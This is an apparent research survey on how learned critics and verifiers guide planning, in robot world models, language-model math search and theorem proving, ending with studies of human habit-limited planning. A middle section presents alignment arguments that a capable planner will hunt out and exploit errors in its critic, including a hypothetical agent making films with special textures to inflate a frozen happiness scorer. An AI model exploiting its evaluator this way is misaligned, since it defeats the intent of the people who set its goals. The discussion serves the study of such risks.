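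If the critic overrates such an action, the data contains nothing to correct the error. The policy learns to prefer actions that the critic rates highly, so it moves towards the overrated one, and the inflated estimate then enters the targets for earlier states. This is another selection effect, which operates during training.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small graph that has two end states, the worse of which the critic overrates. When the agent starts on the left, a one-step lookahead leads it to the better state and a reward of 10. It never visits the overrated state, so the error remains and leads it there when it later starts on the right. An agent without lookahead would have visited the overrated state during training and discovered the error. Lookahead can therefore keep an error from affecting an agent's choices in familiar situations while leaving it uncorrected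 for unfamiliar ones.

Lin and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted return over 100 episodes in which the learned policy acted by itself:

| Simulated task | Numbers needed to specify an action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, crossing slides | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

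In the high-dimensional tasks, the estimates did not converge towards the true values as training continued. The percentages don't measure tail error, because they compare the critic's estimates with the learned policy's return rather than the best obtainable return. A weak policy's low return makes the percentage larger, and part of the excess may be return that a better policy could earn. The percentages also don't show how much the error varies between the states a planner compares, and only that variation changes the planner's choice.

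Lin and colleagues derive a theoretical limit on how far the planner's performance can exceed the policy's. The limit for each round of training includes the previous round's gap multiplied by a factor above 1. They acknowledge that the limit is loose, and a growing upper limit doesn't prove that the gap itself grows, so their case rests mainly on the measurements.

### Constraining the policy

Lin and colleagues address this problem by keeping the learned policy close to the planner. They add a term to the policy's training objective that favours actions the planner was likely to take, so the critic has to estimate the value of fewer actions that are missing from the data. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. Sikchi and colleagues had earlier constrained the planner to stay near the policy, which Lin and colleagues argue restricts exploration.

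With the constraint, the critic's estimates came much closer to the actual returns in all four tasks. Mean return more than doubled across the humanoid tasks of HumanoidBench, a set of simulated locomotion problems. On seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the average gain was slight, with clear improvements for the dog but not for the humanoid.

In two tasks, the researchers also tested a policy trained only to imitate the planner, without using the critic's value estimates. It did almost as well, which supports their explanation that the problem comes from applying the critic to untried actions. But the policy also supplies candidate action sequences to the planner, so some of the gain may come from better candidates rather than more accurate values.

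The constraint does not help on every task. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) later trained the constrained version themselves. It scored 852 on the running task, against 196 for TD-MPC2 with less training. On a hard balancing task, it scored 98 and TD-MPC2 scored 102.

### Changing how the critic learns and how the planner uses it

Boyalakuntla and colleagues kept the policy constraint and made three further changes, calling the result PL-MPC:

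- The critic's target covers three rewards before the bootstrap instead of one. These are observed rewards where the stored segment is long enough, and predictions from the world model where it is not.
- The planner uses a lower tail value where several critics disagree. It subtracts up to half the standard deviation of their estimates.
- The policy imitates the planner's actions more strongly when they come from episodes with high returns.

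Only the target changes how the critic learns. The disagreement penalty acts directly on selection by offsetting part of the error when one critic overrates a state. It does not correct an error that all the critics share.

The score rose from 98 to 387 on the hard balancing task and from 199 to 466 on a hurdles task. Removing only the disagreement penalty lowered these scores to 206 and 296, so the penalty appears to help. All of these scores are averages over three training runs, which varied widely. The standard deviations for the full method were 255 and 200.

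Removing the longer target lowered the balancing score to 186 but raised the hurdles score to 530. Xu and colleagues showed that observed rewards are also biased when they come from a different policy's actions, and here they come from past versions of the planner. Across thirteen humanoid tasks, PL-MPC beat the constrained version on eight and did worse on five, including running, where it scored 658 and the constrained version scored 852.

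Boyalakuntla and colleagues did not measure how accurate the critic's values were. Their results show that changing the critic's training and its use in planning can improve performance, but not that the improvement came from less overestimation.

### Plans that work only in the world model

A planner can also get a high score by exploiting errors in the world model. The simulated end state may deserve its high value, but taking the planned actions may not lead there. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. Their planners had no learned value function. They tried to minimize the distance between the final simulated state and a goal state, so any difference between the simulated and actual distance came from the world model.

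The experiments compared a gradient-based planner with the cross-entropy method, which relies on sampling. The gradient-based planner calculates how a small change to each action would alter the predicted distance, then adjusts all the actions to reduce it. On 50 unseen maze problems, this planner steadily reduced the predicted distance, but the actual distance did not improve. The cross-entropy method reduced both, with practically no gap between them.

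Agrawal and colleagues proposed two explanations. Gradient steps might take the model into states that were not in its training data, where its errors compound. Or the predicted distance might change so irregularly with the actions that gradients lead into false minima.

Researchers tested the idea about unseen states by running the planner's action sequences in a simulator, recording the true outcomes and retraining the world model on them. The retraining did not shrink the gap. Success with gradient planning rose from 68% to 88% in the maze but stayed at 76% and 80% in two other tasks.

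Training the model on slightly altered states and actions, chosen to cause the largest prediction errors, made the predicted distance vary more smoothly with the actions and reduced the gap. Success rose to 98% in the maze and to 92% and 96% in the other two tasks, matching or beating the sampling planner in all three. Missing data was therefore probably not the main cause, although the altered examples may have covered some states missing from the original data.

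Agrawal and colleagues show that exploitation depends on how a planner searches as well as on the model's errors. The sampling planner did better than gradient planning in some settings, but it did worse at the longest horizon on a task with 48-dimensional body movements.

### Keeping the search near familiar actions

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits exploitation by restricting the plans that a robot considers. An existing policy normally controls the robot, while a learned value function tracks its progress. When progress appears to stall, a planner takes over for a few steps. It searches a world model for actions that lead to states from which the policy is likely to finish the task.

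The search starts from the action sequence that the policy proposes and varies it only in combinations of movements that are common in recorded data. For a plan of ten actions with six numbers each, it searches 13 directions out of 60. Crosby and colleagues say this reduces exploitation of the world model but does not eliminate it.

Over 3,000 paired trials on ten simulated tasks, the planner raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. It turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures. The success rate fell slightly on one task because the world model sometimes predicted a successful grasp of a thin wine bottle when the real action knocked it over.

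On four of the tasks, replacing the data-based directions with generic smooth noise lowered the success rate from 80.9% to 76.2%. The restriction therefore helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from less exploitation and how much from more efficient search.

In another substitution, Crosby and colleagues replaced their value function with one that classified how far the task had progressed, leaving the planner and world model unchanged. Over 1,200 trials, the planner turned 152 failures into successes, down from 211, and 120 successes into failures, up from 38. They suggest that the replacement could still detect failures well but gave the planner a poorer target. This would mean that a value function can be accurate enough to monitor a policy but too inaccurate to plan with.

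In a smaller test, using one value network instead of the average of five also lowered success, from 82.3% to 74.0%. Averaging should make the planner less likely to pick overrated states, because the average of five independent errors is typically less than half the size of a single error. But the same networks determine when the planner intervenes, so the drop could also come from mistimed interventions.

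### A stronger optimiser without more optimism

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, looked for exploitation and found little sign of it. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals, and touching a hazard ended the episode. Its world model and value function were trained on recorded data and could not be corrected by further experience.

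Younger compared two sampling planners with a gradient-based one. The gradient-based planner repeatedly solves a simpler approximation of the problem around its current plan. In its main version, it starts from the best plan found by a small sampling search and accepts only changes that improve the plan's score. If finer optimisation led to more exploitation, this planner's predictions should have exceeded its actual returns by more than the sampling planners' predictions exceeded theirs.

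Every planner overestimated its return, by an average of 2.05 to 2.19 with a ten-step lookahead and 2.41 to 2.56 with thirty steps. These errors are large for a task where reaching a goal earns a bonus of 1. Younger attributes them to the training method, which deliberately fits the value function to the better outcomes in the data. With thirty steps, the main gradient-based planner overestimated by only 0.02 to 0.05 more than the samplers, a difference that could be chance.

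The gradient-based planner that started from a sampled plan had a much clearer advantage in actual return. It earned about 1 unit more than either sampler at thirty steps with the same computing time, so at least some of the improvement it found in the model was real. Without the sampled starting plan, though, the gradient-based planner was the most optimistic of all at twenty and thirty steps. It also hit hazards in 58% of episodes in the main comparison, against 21% with the sampled start.

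The samplers' results also give only weak evidence that more search does harm. On the easier task, 128 times as many samples raised one sampler's return from 0.87 to 1.15 and lowered the other's from 0.98 to 0.94. The second sampler's rate of hitting hazards rose from 18% to 26%, but each figure comes from 120 episodes, so the increase could be chance. On the harder task, more samples raised both samplers' returns.

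These results do not prove that exploitation is rare. All the planners optimised against the same value function, so they may all have selected for its errors to a similar degree, and Younger did not compare their plans with unoptimised ones. The robot's actions also had only two dimensions, and its networks used smooth activation functions, which Agrawal and colleagues' results suggest may make gradients more reliable.

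The measurement also leaves out the most dangerous moments. Younger used only time steps at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, so that predictions could be compared with nearly complete returns. An episode ends when the robot hits a hazard, and about two thirds of those collisions happened within the first 300 steps, so most failed episodes contributed almost nothing to the average.

A separate check partly fills this gap. The world model included a network that predicted the distance to the nearest hazard. For each planner, 93% to 98% of collisions followed a plan that this network had marked as unsafe. The planners mostly failed to find a safe plan, and only rarely chose an unsafe plan that the network had judged safe.

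### The argument that a capable planner will find the anomalies

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that selection becomes much more dangerous as agents grow more capable. His argument, together with a related one from the AI researchers Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, rests on four premises:

1. The critic seriously overrates some plans that are unlike anything in its training.
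2. The planner's search finds those plans.
3. A more capable agent is better at finding them or carrying them out.
4. The agent chooses what to do by searching for the highest score.

We have good evidence that critics make large errors. TD-MPC2's critic sometimes estimated returns more than twenty times what its policy achieved, and KataGo often estimated a high chance of winning just before it lost. Byrnes is concerned with agents that can invent new technology and whose plans could change the world in unprecedented ways. Their critics would have to generalise much further than a robot's. We can infer little from the measurements so far about how often such a critic would rate a disastrous plan above every good one.

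Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that a single such error can lead a sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst outcome. Their simplest model has finitely many states, each of which people rate from 0 to 1. If the ratings are not all the same and no state is perfect, there is always a value function that is wrong about only one state and has this effect.

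In one example, two trains are approaching a junction. People rate the four possible outcomes 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1 will cause a crash. This shows that such an error is possible but not that it is likely. If we picked one of the four outcomes at random and replaced its rating with a random number between 0 and 1, the crash would have the highest rating 2.5% of the time.

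Byrnes expects that the planner won't run into the critic's errors at random, because its search is "actively seeking out such anomalies". People would see the resulting plan as exploiting a flaw in the critic, but to the agent it would look like a clever solution. In one of his examples, an agent has a frozen network that scores human happiness. The agent finds that films of happy people raise the score, starts making its own films, and discovers that certain visual textures raise the score much further.

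Evidence that planners find such flaws is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues' gradient-based planner clearly exploited its world model, but their sampling planner did not in the same maze. Younger's stronger optimiser achieved a higher real return with no clear increase in optimism. These studies support a narrower premise, that exploitation depends on the search method, the smoothness of the learned networks and which plans the search can reach.

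Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that a better world model can make the pursuit of a wrong goal worse. A poor model can prevent an agent from reaching a state that its value function overrates. In Wang, Fan and Huang's grid, one wrong prediction about the key kept the agent from ever reaching its goal, and the same mistake would also have kept it from reaching a wrong goal. Improving the model removes plans that succeed only in simulation, but it also helps the agent reach overrated states through plans that actually work.

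None of the planning experiments above tests this directly. Agrawal and colleagues improved a world model and the agent did better, but its goal was correct. A direct test would keep a value function with a known error unchanged, improve only the world model, and record how often the agent reached the overrated state. KataGo already had an exact model of the rules, and it lost fewer games when it searched more. Extra computation can therefore expose an error by extending the lookahead past the overrated state, or exploit it by adding more candidate plans that end there.

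### Whether an agent has to search for the highest score

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the premise that an agent must search all possible plans for the one with the highest score. A person who wants to earn a million dollars builds on methods that have worked before, rather than looking for the plan that would most strongly convince them that they had succeeded. An agent that could reflect on its own planning might foresee that an unrestricted search would return a plan that fools its critic, and choose another way to plan.

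On this view, a value function only has to be right about the plans that the agent's habits and knowledge lead it to consider. An agent that wants diamonds would study geology or visit a jeweller, and neither would normally lead it to an object that counts as a diamond only because of a flaw in the agent's idea of one.

Critics answer that a strong agent will still compare many plans, including some unlike any it has seen. Good habits also depend on a reliable measure of which past plans worked, so an error in that measure would shape the habits. The critics add that intelligent people reach strange conclusions from familiar values. Someone who has learned to value saving lives might propose freezing people's heads so that computers can simulate their minds later, although none of the experiences that taught them this value involved anything like that.

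The dispute is partly about which agents people will build. MuZero and the robot controllers search for plans with high scores and don't reflect on whether this way of planning is wise, so Byrnes's description fits them better than Turner's alternative. But they don't search all plans. MuZero's policy prior directs its search, and Crosby and colleagues' planner stays near a policy's proposals. Those limits come from training or from designers, not from the agent's own judgement that wider search would be unsafe.

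In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes warns about agents that choose actions through reinforcement learning and search. His warning doesn't cover current language models, which he thinks still get most of their abilities from imitation.

Designers can also weaken the search. Cross and colleagues favour *quantilizers*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of actions instead of taking the top one. In the earlier example, one plan in 10,000 is a disaster with a very high score. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% would choose a disaster 1% of the time, however many plans it compared. It would also perform somewhat worse. If the ordinary plans' scores follow a normal distribution, its choice would average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100,000 would be 4.4 above.

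Another option is to penalise plans that differ too much from the training data. Byrnes thinks this is promising but warns that the obvious versions would severely impair an agent's ability to learn new things and do research. Crosby and colleagues' robot avoids much of that problem because it already has a competent policy and needs only a short correction before returning to it. An agent meant to find a plan that nobody has tried would have no such policy to stay close to.

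## Language models that plan with a verifier

In a search over text, a language model proposes steps, a verifier scores them, and a fixed procedure selects which to keep. The search stays close to the language model's policy because it can choose only among continuations the model has written.

### How the loop works

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a simple version called beam search. In one of their settings, it solves a mathematics problem like this:

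1. The language model writes 64 possible first steps.
2. The verifier scores all 64, and the search keeps the best eight.
3. The model writes eight continuations of each, which makes 64 candidates again.
4. The search repeats the scoring and writing until all eight solutions reach an answer.

The search never returns to a path it has discarded. It looks only one step ahead, so its choice of path depends almost entirely on what the verifier's score measures.

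### What the score measures

An *outcome-supervised value model* estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in a correct answer, so its score is a tail value. To train one, Yu and colleagues had the language model write 100 solutions to each training problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) explains that giving every step the label of the final answer trains the value model to predict the outcome from the middle of a solution.

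A *process reward model* scores whether the current step is correct, which makes it closer to a reward than to a value estimate. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) points out that this local score cannot show how a step contributes to eventual success. Suppose a solution multiplies both sides of an equation by 7 for no reason. The step is correct, so a process reward model should score it highly, but a value model's estimate should not rise. If two mistakes cancel out and the answer is right, a process reward model should give both steps low scores, while a value model has learned to predict success.

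The usual training method blurs this distinction. To avoid labelling steps by hand, developers have a language model complete a partial solution several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that training on these counts brings the principles of a value model into the process reward model. According to *SCAN* (2025), the result estimates only the potential of the model that wrote the completions. A verifier's name is therefore not a reliable guide to what it measures, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers define process reward models as value functions. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* trains a single verifier on both the correctness of each step and the share of completions that succeed.

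An *exact checker* applies fixed rules. Lean, for example, either accepts or rejects a finished proof. It also checks unfinished proofs in a limited way. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that every tactic that runs without an error is a sound step, even if it does nothing to finish the proof. But Lean doesn't estimate whether the rest can be proved. A sound tactic can replace a true theorem with a stronger, false claim, and no later step can then complete the proof.

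AlphaProof uses a learned estimate of how many tactics the longest branch of the proof still needs. Hubert and colleagues trained this estimate on completed proofs and disproofs, leaving out failed attempts, so any value it gives an unprovable goal is an extrapolation.

### When more search solves fewer problems

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes complete solutions independently, without a verifier. They used two seven-billion-parameter language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each method produced between 1 and 32 finished solutions per problem. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

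Search beat repeated sampling when each method produced one solution, but did worse when each produced many. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model was more than 20 percentage points ahead at one solution, behind at 16 and about 5 points behind at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with a value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search generated far more text even when it did worse, because it wrote eight candidate steps for every path it kept.

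The losses were largest on hard problems, where search should help most. These are the differences in coverage between search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points:

| Verifier and number of solutions | Easiest MATH problems | Hardest MATH problems | Hardest problems, with none in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1 | +11.6 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model, 32 | −3.1 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
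| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and counted it as sound if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with a value model, the verifier had discarded every sound partial solution at some step. In the rest, the language model had failed to generate one.

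Such mistakes accumulate because the search cannot undo them. If each step has a 5% chance of discarding every sound path, a sound path survives 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The search fails the other 64% of the time, even if the language model always proposes a sound continuation. Repeated sampling has no such limit. If the model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 36% after 22 attempts, the same as for the search, and 87% after 100.

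Keeping more paths lowers the risk at each step. If that risk falls from 5% to 1%, a sound path survives 20 steps 82% of the time. Keeping more paths helped in the experiments, but even with 16, the verifier kept a sound path much less often than a perfect selector would. Generating more candidates without keeping more helped little and sometimes hurt, as expected from the selection effect. Pruning may not explain the whole gap, since solutions from one beam search often share their early steps, and more varied solutions tend to give higher coverage.

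Yu and colleagues improved selection by choosing paths partly at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a higher chance of survival instead of keeping the top eight. The most random setting made little use of the verifier's scores, yet on problems from a difficulty level missing from the training data, it kept a sound path about 11 percentage points more often than strict ranking did. As a second remedy, they had the language model finish each partial solution once and used the verifier to score the finished version. This helped most when the search did not use the original score at all, which suggests that the verifier's scores were more accurate for finished solutions than for unfinished ones.

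The verifiers were no larger than the language models they judged, and the researchers did not test whether bigger verifiers or more training data would remove the problem. A better verifier would raise the limit on performance, but errors at any fixed rate would still compound over a long enough solution.

AlphaProof kept improving with more search. Raising its search budget from two minutes to twelve hours on one processor increased the share of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems it proved from 33% to 44%. One of its many differences from the beam search is that it keeps its whole search tree and can return to any state in it, so a low estimate delays a path without eliminating it. Lean can also verify with certainty any proof the search finds.

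### Backtracking under an imperfect verifier

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, developed a method of going back that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Their algorithm, VGB, samples responses instead of looking for the one with the highest score. It aims for the distribution

p\*(y) ∝ p(y) · w(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the language model writes response y by itself, and w(y) is a weight that grows with the response's reward. If responses are simply right or wrong, w is 1 or 0, and the target is the model's own distribution restricted to right responses. The true value V of a partial response is the average weight of the model's completions of it.

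If V were known exactly, a sampler could build the response one token at a time, choosing each token with probability proportional to the model's probability for it times V of the response so far with that token added. With a learned estimate V̂, small errors add up. In one example from the paper, the only acceptable letters are *a* and *b*, which should be equally common, but V̂ is 10% too high after every *a*. The sampler then picks *a* 52.4% of the time. Over ten letters the difference is hard to notice, but over 1,000 it produces about 524 *a*s instead of 500, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations.

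In another example, V̂ is always one step late. It doesn't help choose the next token, so the sampler behaves as if it had no verifier. But a late estimate can still show that the previous token was a mistake, which is useful to an algorithm that can erase it.

VGB treats all partial responses as a tree and walks around in it at random. Half the time it stays where it is. Otherwise it either adds a token or deletes the last one, with these relative weights:

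- adding a token: the model's probability for that token times V̂ of the longer text;
- deleting the last token: V̂ of the current text.

The weights make each forward move balance the corresponding backward move. Let p(s) be the probability that the language model begins its response with the text s. If we multiply the weights at each text s by p(s), the move from s to a longer text s′ and the move back both have weight p(s′)V̂(s′). In such a walk, the long-run share of time spent at each point is proportional to the total weight of its connections. A finished response y has only one connection, back to the text before its last token. If the algorithm uses the exact score for finished responses, that connection has weight p(y)w(y), which is the target. Errors in V̂ on unfinished text therefore affect how long the walk takes but not how it divides its time among finished responses, much as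 potentials in reward shaping don't change which policy is optimal.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if V̂ is always within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, the number of moves needed grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴, where H is the length of the response. For a response of 1,000 tokens, H² is a million. The walk may stop on unfinished text, and rerunning it until it produces a complete response can raise the total to about H³, but a known modification brings this back to H². If the model instead writes whole responses until one passes, the number of attempts can grow exponentially with length.

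If there is no exact final score and V̂ is accurate only on average, VGB is guaranteed to give typical responses from the target distribution a reasonable chance of appearing, but not to reproduce the distribution.

The experiments were small. One used a language model trained on sequences of 32 brackets, starting from an unusual opening. None of the tested versions of methods that choose among blocks of text clearly beat VGB there on both accuracy and variety. In writing test cases for a Python function, VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 70, compared with 92 for the token-by-token sampler, with no clear difference on two other measures. VGB also wrote more coherent sentences when the letter *e* was forbidden. These gains mostly required extra computation. The researchers stopped each walk at its first finished response, which the theorem does not cover. None of the tasks involved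 a long mathematical argument.

Another result in the paper distinguishes two kinds of verifier error. If V̂ is the exact value function for a slightly different reward, the token-by-token sampler's errors do not grow with length, and the agent in effect pursues that other reward. The errors compound when V̂ is not the value function of any reward, so its estimates at different steps are inconsistent.

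### When the proposer has tendencies of its own

The target distribution gives a direct answer to where the goal lies. In the standard case, w(y) is exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly the language model's own habits count. Taking logarithms gives

log p\*(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β + constant

The proposer contributes the first term and the scorer the second. Suppose a language model solves a task by method A 99% of the time and by method B 1% of the time, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The combined system uses B 2.7% of the time when β is 1 and 99.6% of the time when β is 0.1. An observer would attribute opposite preferences to these two systems, although they share the same language model and reward. As with reward and value, the division between proposer and scorer is partly a convention, because an engineer could count log p(y) as part of the reward.

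A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates has no such formula, but the proposer still determines which candidates the verifier scores, much as MuZero's policy prior limits which moves its search visits. When the verifier scores candidates equally, the result also depends on the proposer. A proof checker accepts a convoluted proof as readily as a short one if both are valid, and a test suite gives the same score to any two programs that pass the same tests.

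The proposer influences the value model too. Suppose one route through a problem requires a difficult integral that a small language model gets right 10% of the time and a large one 95% of the time, while another route works 60% of the time for both. A value model trained on the small model's completions will score the second route higher. If engineers replace only the proposer, the value model will still score the second route higher, even though the first is now the better one.

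### Weak proposers and weak scorers

A system that paired a perfect checker with a proposer of random text would rarely achieve anything, but whatever it did achieve would reflect the checker's standard. If the proposer were capable and the scores were random, the system would do whatever the proposer tends to do. Real systems fall between these extremes.

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) paired two language models with the proof checker Lean on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Each model first wrote five complete proofs per theorem. If all five failed, a search continued from the parts that Lean had accepted. The search raised the share of theorems proved from 71.7% to 86.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 61.1% to 82.8% for the weaker GPT-6 Luna. The gap between the two models shrank from 10.6 points to 4.1, so an exact checker made up for much but not all of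 the weaker model's disadvantage.

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics, with four and eight billion parameters, to read a larger coding agent's work every five or ten steps and write advice. On 500 software issues from SWE-Bench Verified, the trained critics raised the success rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. The larger model read the advice but chose every action itself, and the critics never scored or discarded a plan.

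### What critics changed in recent agents

Several studies from 2026 removed or added a critic and left the rest of the agent alone. The theorem-proving rows below come from *VERITAS*, whose critic rated partial proofs and cut the search budget for theorems that looked hopeless:

| Agent | With the critic | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 212 of 244 proved; search cost $0.77 | 213 proved; $1.08 |
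| Theorem prover, GPT-6 Luna | 202 of 244 proved; search cost $1.36 | 207 proved; $1.72 |
| Coding agent, critic picks each action | 51 of 100 issues solved; 12.2 steps | 57 solved; 15.2 steps |
| Coding agent Qwen3-32B, advice from Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.8% of issues solved; $0.28 per issue | 8.8% solved; $0.05 |

In the theorem provers, the critic reduced the computation needed for the search but did not extend what the search could prove. The critic's judgements were informative, since the search proved only 3 of the 52 theorems that the critic gave less than a 10% chance, compared with 60 of the other 84. But the critic probably also prevented GPT-6 Luna from proving a few theorems, since three runs of the full system proved between 202 and 204. The difference for Claude Haiku 5.5 is within the normal variation between runs.

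Acharya and colleagues found that Lean's error messages mattered more. When the model that writes the proofs couldn't see rejected attempts or their error messages, it proved four or five fewer theorems. The search found about 70% of its proofs by the end of the first round, so it resembled a few rounds of informed rewriting more than deep planning.

The coding agent in the third row comes from *SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan, 2026). Its critic learned from hand-designed rewards for signs of progress, such as opening relevant files, editing the right one and not repeating actions. The training targets included discounted later rewards, so the critic estimated a return, but the reward barely tracked success, averaging 0.489 on solved tasks and 0.482 on unsolved ones. The agent took fewer steps and solved six fewer issues. With 100 tasks, that drop could be due to chance, but such a score does little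 to steer a planner toward actions that fix the bug.

Other results favour critics. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes a search over modified versions of a coding agent, in which a language model judge compares versions in pairs. On 60 coding tasks, the versions chosen with the judge did better than those chosen from test results and exploration alone, and they still did better when the researchers repeated the evaluation. The judge helped where the test results were noisy.

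Whether a prover needs a learned critic may depend on its proposer. According to *NanoProof*, the BFS-Prover developers argue that simple best-first search with a large pretrained language model and no learned critic can beat AlphaZero-style tree search. Nobody has established whether this also holds for provers that split a theorem into independent goals and train a critic on them.

Backtracking is difficult on the web. *TreeFlex* (2026) describes an agent by Koh and colleagues that uses a language model's value estimates to decide which page to explore next, and returns to earlier pages by resetting the site and replaying its actions. This method cannot undo a payment or a sent message. *TreeSeeker* (2026) applies backtracking to web research, where abandoning a branch of the search does no harm. Its agent rates each branch for value, remaining uncertainty and risk, and returns to an earlier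 branch point when a branch is unproductive.

### Planning inside one chain of thought

In all these systems, a program outside the language model runs the search. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the main way language agents have used search. But a language model can also try an approach, reject it and start again within a single stretch of text.

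Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that hard problems require search, but that textbooks print finished proofs without the failed attempts that led to them. Their example is a 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about a line rotating around a set of points. The solution takes a few sentences, but its first step makes sense only to someone who already knows the rest. They propose training language models on written records of searches and then with reinforcement learning, so that the models learn to search as they write.

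They also argue that OpenAI's o1 models already did this. On a set of competition problems, most language models wrote solutions about as long as human ones, while the o1 models wrote much more, and their lead in accuracy generally grew as the problems got harder. This is consistent with internal search. But a model could also write more because it calculates in smaller steps or checks its work, without comparing alternative plans.

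When the search runs outside the language model, an engineer can replace the verifier, extend the lookahead or list the paths that the search discarded. A single chain of thought, like the combined proposer and scorer in *Aristotle*, has no separate value function to remove. The chain of thought may record that the model abandoned an idea, but the written reason may not be what caused the decision.

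The two forms can also be combined. If the proposer in an external search is a model that reasons at length before it answers, it may consider and reject many plans before the verifier scores any. The verifier's scores then explain only the choice among the plans the model proposes.

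## Experiments that locate the goal in one component or another

Engineers can replace the parts of MuZero or a robot controller one at a time to test which part a choice depends on. Psychologists asking a similar question about animals could not replace parts, so they changed the outcome instead.

### The revaluation test

A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter takes the lever away and makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. When the lever returns, pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn the food's new value by pressing. If the rat presses less than before, it must be combining what it knows about the lever with what the food is worth to it now. If it presses just as much, its pressing depends on something that the change in the food's value didn't affect.

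Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it depends on the outcome's current value, and habitual if it doesn't. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* gives the example of Tom, who drinks a beer after work. If he drinks it to get drunk, he will accept any other drink that has the same effect. If it is a habit, his drinking depends more on the time and place. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, an influential account holds that a rodent's lever pressing starts out goal-directed and becomes habitual as the link between situation and response strengthens.

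An agent that chooses actions from a value function without simulating anything should behave like the rat with a habit, while one that simulates everything to the end should adapt at once. The plan score predicts what an agent with a short lookahead will do.

### What the plan score predicts

Suppose the reward at step d of a plan changes from r to r′, and the agent's reward model has learned r′. If d is at most the horizon H, the plan's score changes immediately by γ^(d−1)(r′ − r). If d is larger than H, the old reward is still part of the tail value V(s_H), and the score stays the same until training changes V.

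For example, an agent at a fork can enter either of two corridors and cannot turn back. Each corridor gives a reward on the fourth step, 4 on the left and 2 on the right, so the agent has learned to go left. The left reward then drops to 1. With a horizon of four or more, the agent compares 1 with 2 and goes right on its next visit. With a horizon of three, it still compares the learned values of 4 and 2 and goes left.

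How long the mistake lasts depends on how V learns. Suppose the agent bootstraps after every step and replaces each old estimate completely. Its first trip down the left corridor corrects V only for the last state before the reward, its second corrects the state before that, and so on. An agent with horizon H needs d − H such trips before it changes its choice at the fork, so it needs one trip with a horizon of three and three trips with a horizon of one.

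### People plan a few steps and then use stored values

There is evidence that people plan in a similar way. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) proposed that people simulate a few steps and then add a habitual value, stored from past experience, for everything that follows. They call this "plan-until-habit". Their formula is the plan score with the stored value as its last term.

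To test the idea, researchers had volunteers make two choices in a row, each between two pictures. The choices led to one of four final states, only one of which held a point. The point stayed in the same place for about five rounds and then moved. Each choice led to its usual next state 70% of the time and to a different one the other 30%.

In some rounds, the first choice has its usual result, the second has its unusual one, and the player wins the point. A player who plans all the way aims for the winning final state, which is easier to reach through the other first choice, so she switches. A player who plans one step and then relies on habit aims for the intermediate state she has just passed through, so she repeats her first choice. A player who acts on habit alone repeats any first choice that led to a win, even if that choice had its unusual result.

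Fifteen people had two seconds for each response and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and plan-until-habit best explained the first choices, with no contribution from pure habit. Time pressure shifted the mixture towards plan-until-habit, but the groups were small and the shift did not appear in every comparison.

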